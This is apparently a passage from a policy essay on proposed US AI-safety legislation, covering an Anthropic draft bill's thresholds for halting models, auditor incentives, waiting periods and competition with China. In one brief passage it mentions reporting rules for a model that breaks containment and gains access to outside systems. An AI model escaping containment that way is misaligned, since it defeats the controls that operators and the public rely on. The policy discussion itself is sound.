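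Lowering the injury threshold would not make a law cover diffuse harm. The painkiller Vioxx injured far more than 50 people, but nobody could have shown a judge an imminent risk before a clinical trial revealed the pattern. A law aimed at diffuse harm would need to count damage across many incidents, and somebody would have to collect the statistics. The bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would do part of this by having the Energy Department gather data on the likelihood of harms that include damage to civil liberties, competition and the job market. Those harms are the hardest to measure, so a department that could stop a model because of them would have very wide discretion.

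The draft does cover catastrophes, and much of the argument over it has been about them. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, who calls the bar for halting a model absurdly high. According to Calvin, the department must explain in detail why nothing else would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge must consider how a suspension would harm the developer but is not told to consider what might happen without one. If he has read the draft correctly, the imbalance between the two costs would carry over from the company's decision to the judge's. The developer's lawyers could present revenue forecasts, while the department would have to argue from the probability of a catastrophe.

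Cimino replies that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but not with requirements so strict that nobody ever uses it. Anthropic has reason for concern, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the draft is "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a House bill called the FRONTIER Act. He also acknowledges that a president could misuse an emergency shutdown power against a company he disliked.

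Bullock is more critical of the audits because the government would not license the evaluators, and he expects them to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The experiment in Gujarat supports his view, because the companies there also paid their own auditors. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, uses the break-in at Hugging Face to test the thresholds. It caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths, so he concludes that it would have triggered nothing. That seems right about a suspension but not about reporting, since Cimino says the draft requires companies to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. He also says that it lets a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous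 model, which thezvi calls a big improvement.

The draft may never become law. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a different bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said only that bill had a chance of passing before 2027.

### What the rules could cost

Rules can protect the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large companies can afford many lawyers and will help write rules that keep others out. He also says that Amodei thinks a lot about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it, Freedom Bunker reports.

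Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most small companies. It would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, and to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Le Pogam's concern could still apply to a young company about to cross one of those thresholds. In Texas, the bond requirement made drilling cleaner partly by driving out small producers.

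However, the leading companies don't all want the same rules. Anthropic supports an AI safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objects to its language and prefers a requirement like one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A waiting period could also help companies that are behind, because the leader has the best model and loses the most when it can't use that model for research.

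Cheating would undo much of the waiting period's benefit. A company that secretly used a new model for research during that time would gain on every rival that obeyed, and honest companies would have reason to regret the rule. Regulators can count the days after a release, but they can't easily tell whether an experiment was safety research, which is exempt, or something else. Paperwork is not a reliable check either. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another for its real decisions, and he worries that less careful companies could satisfy a reporting law with documents that mean little. Evaluators with real access to a company's computers would make cheating harder in the United States, but American evaluators would have no such access in China unless the two governments agreed to it.

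How much a waiting period would reduce the American lead over China depends on how long it lasts and how often it applies. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new American model were delayed by 30 days, and Chinese companies neither waited nor relied on American models, a six-month lead would be gone after six generations. With a 12-day delay, it would be gone after 15 generations. Amodei proposes slowing China through measures such as tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against the theft of models.

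Users also lose out when a delay turns out to be unnecessary. Amodei himself writes that regulation can reduce the benefits of a technology and that regulators often lack the information to weigh such trade-offs. This weakness is clearest in a flat waiting period, which is the same for a model that could speed up cancer research and one that slightly improves office memos. The harm prevented by waiting may vary just as much between models. Letting an agency lengthen the wait for dangerous models would help, but Amodei's proposal, as reported, includes no way to shorten it for beneficial ones. An official who could shorten the wait would also have the same reasons as a drug reviewer not to do so.
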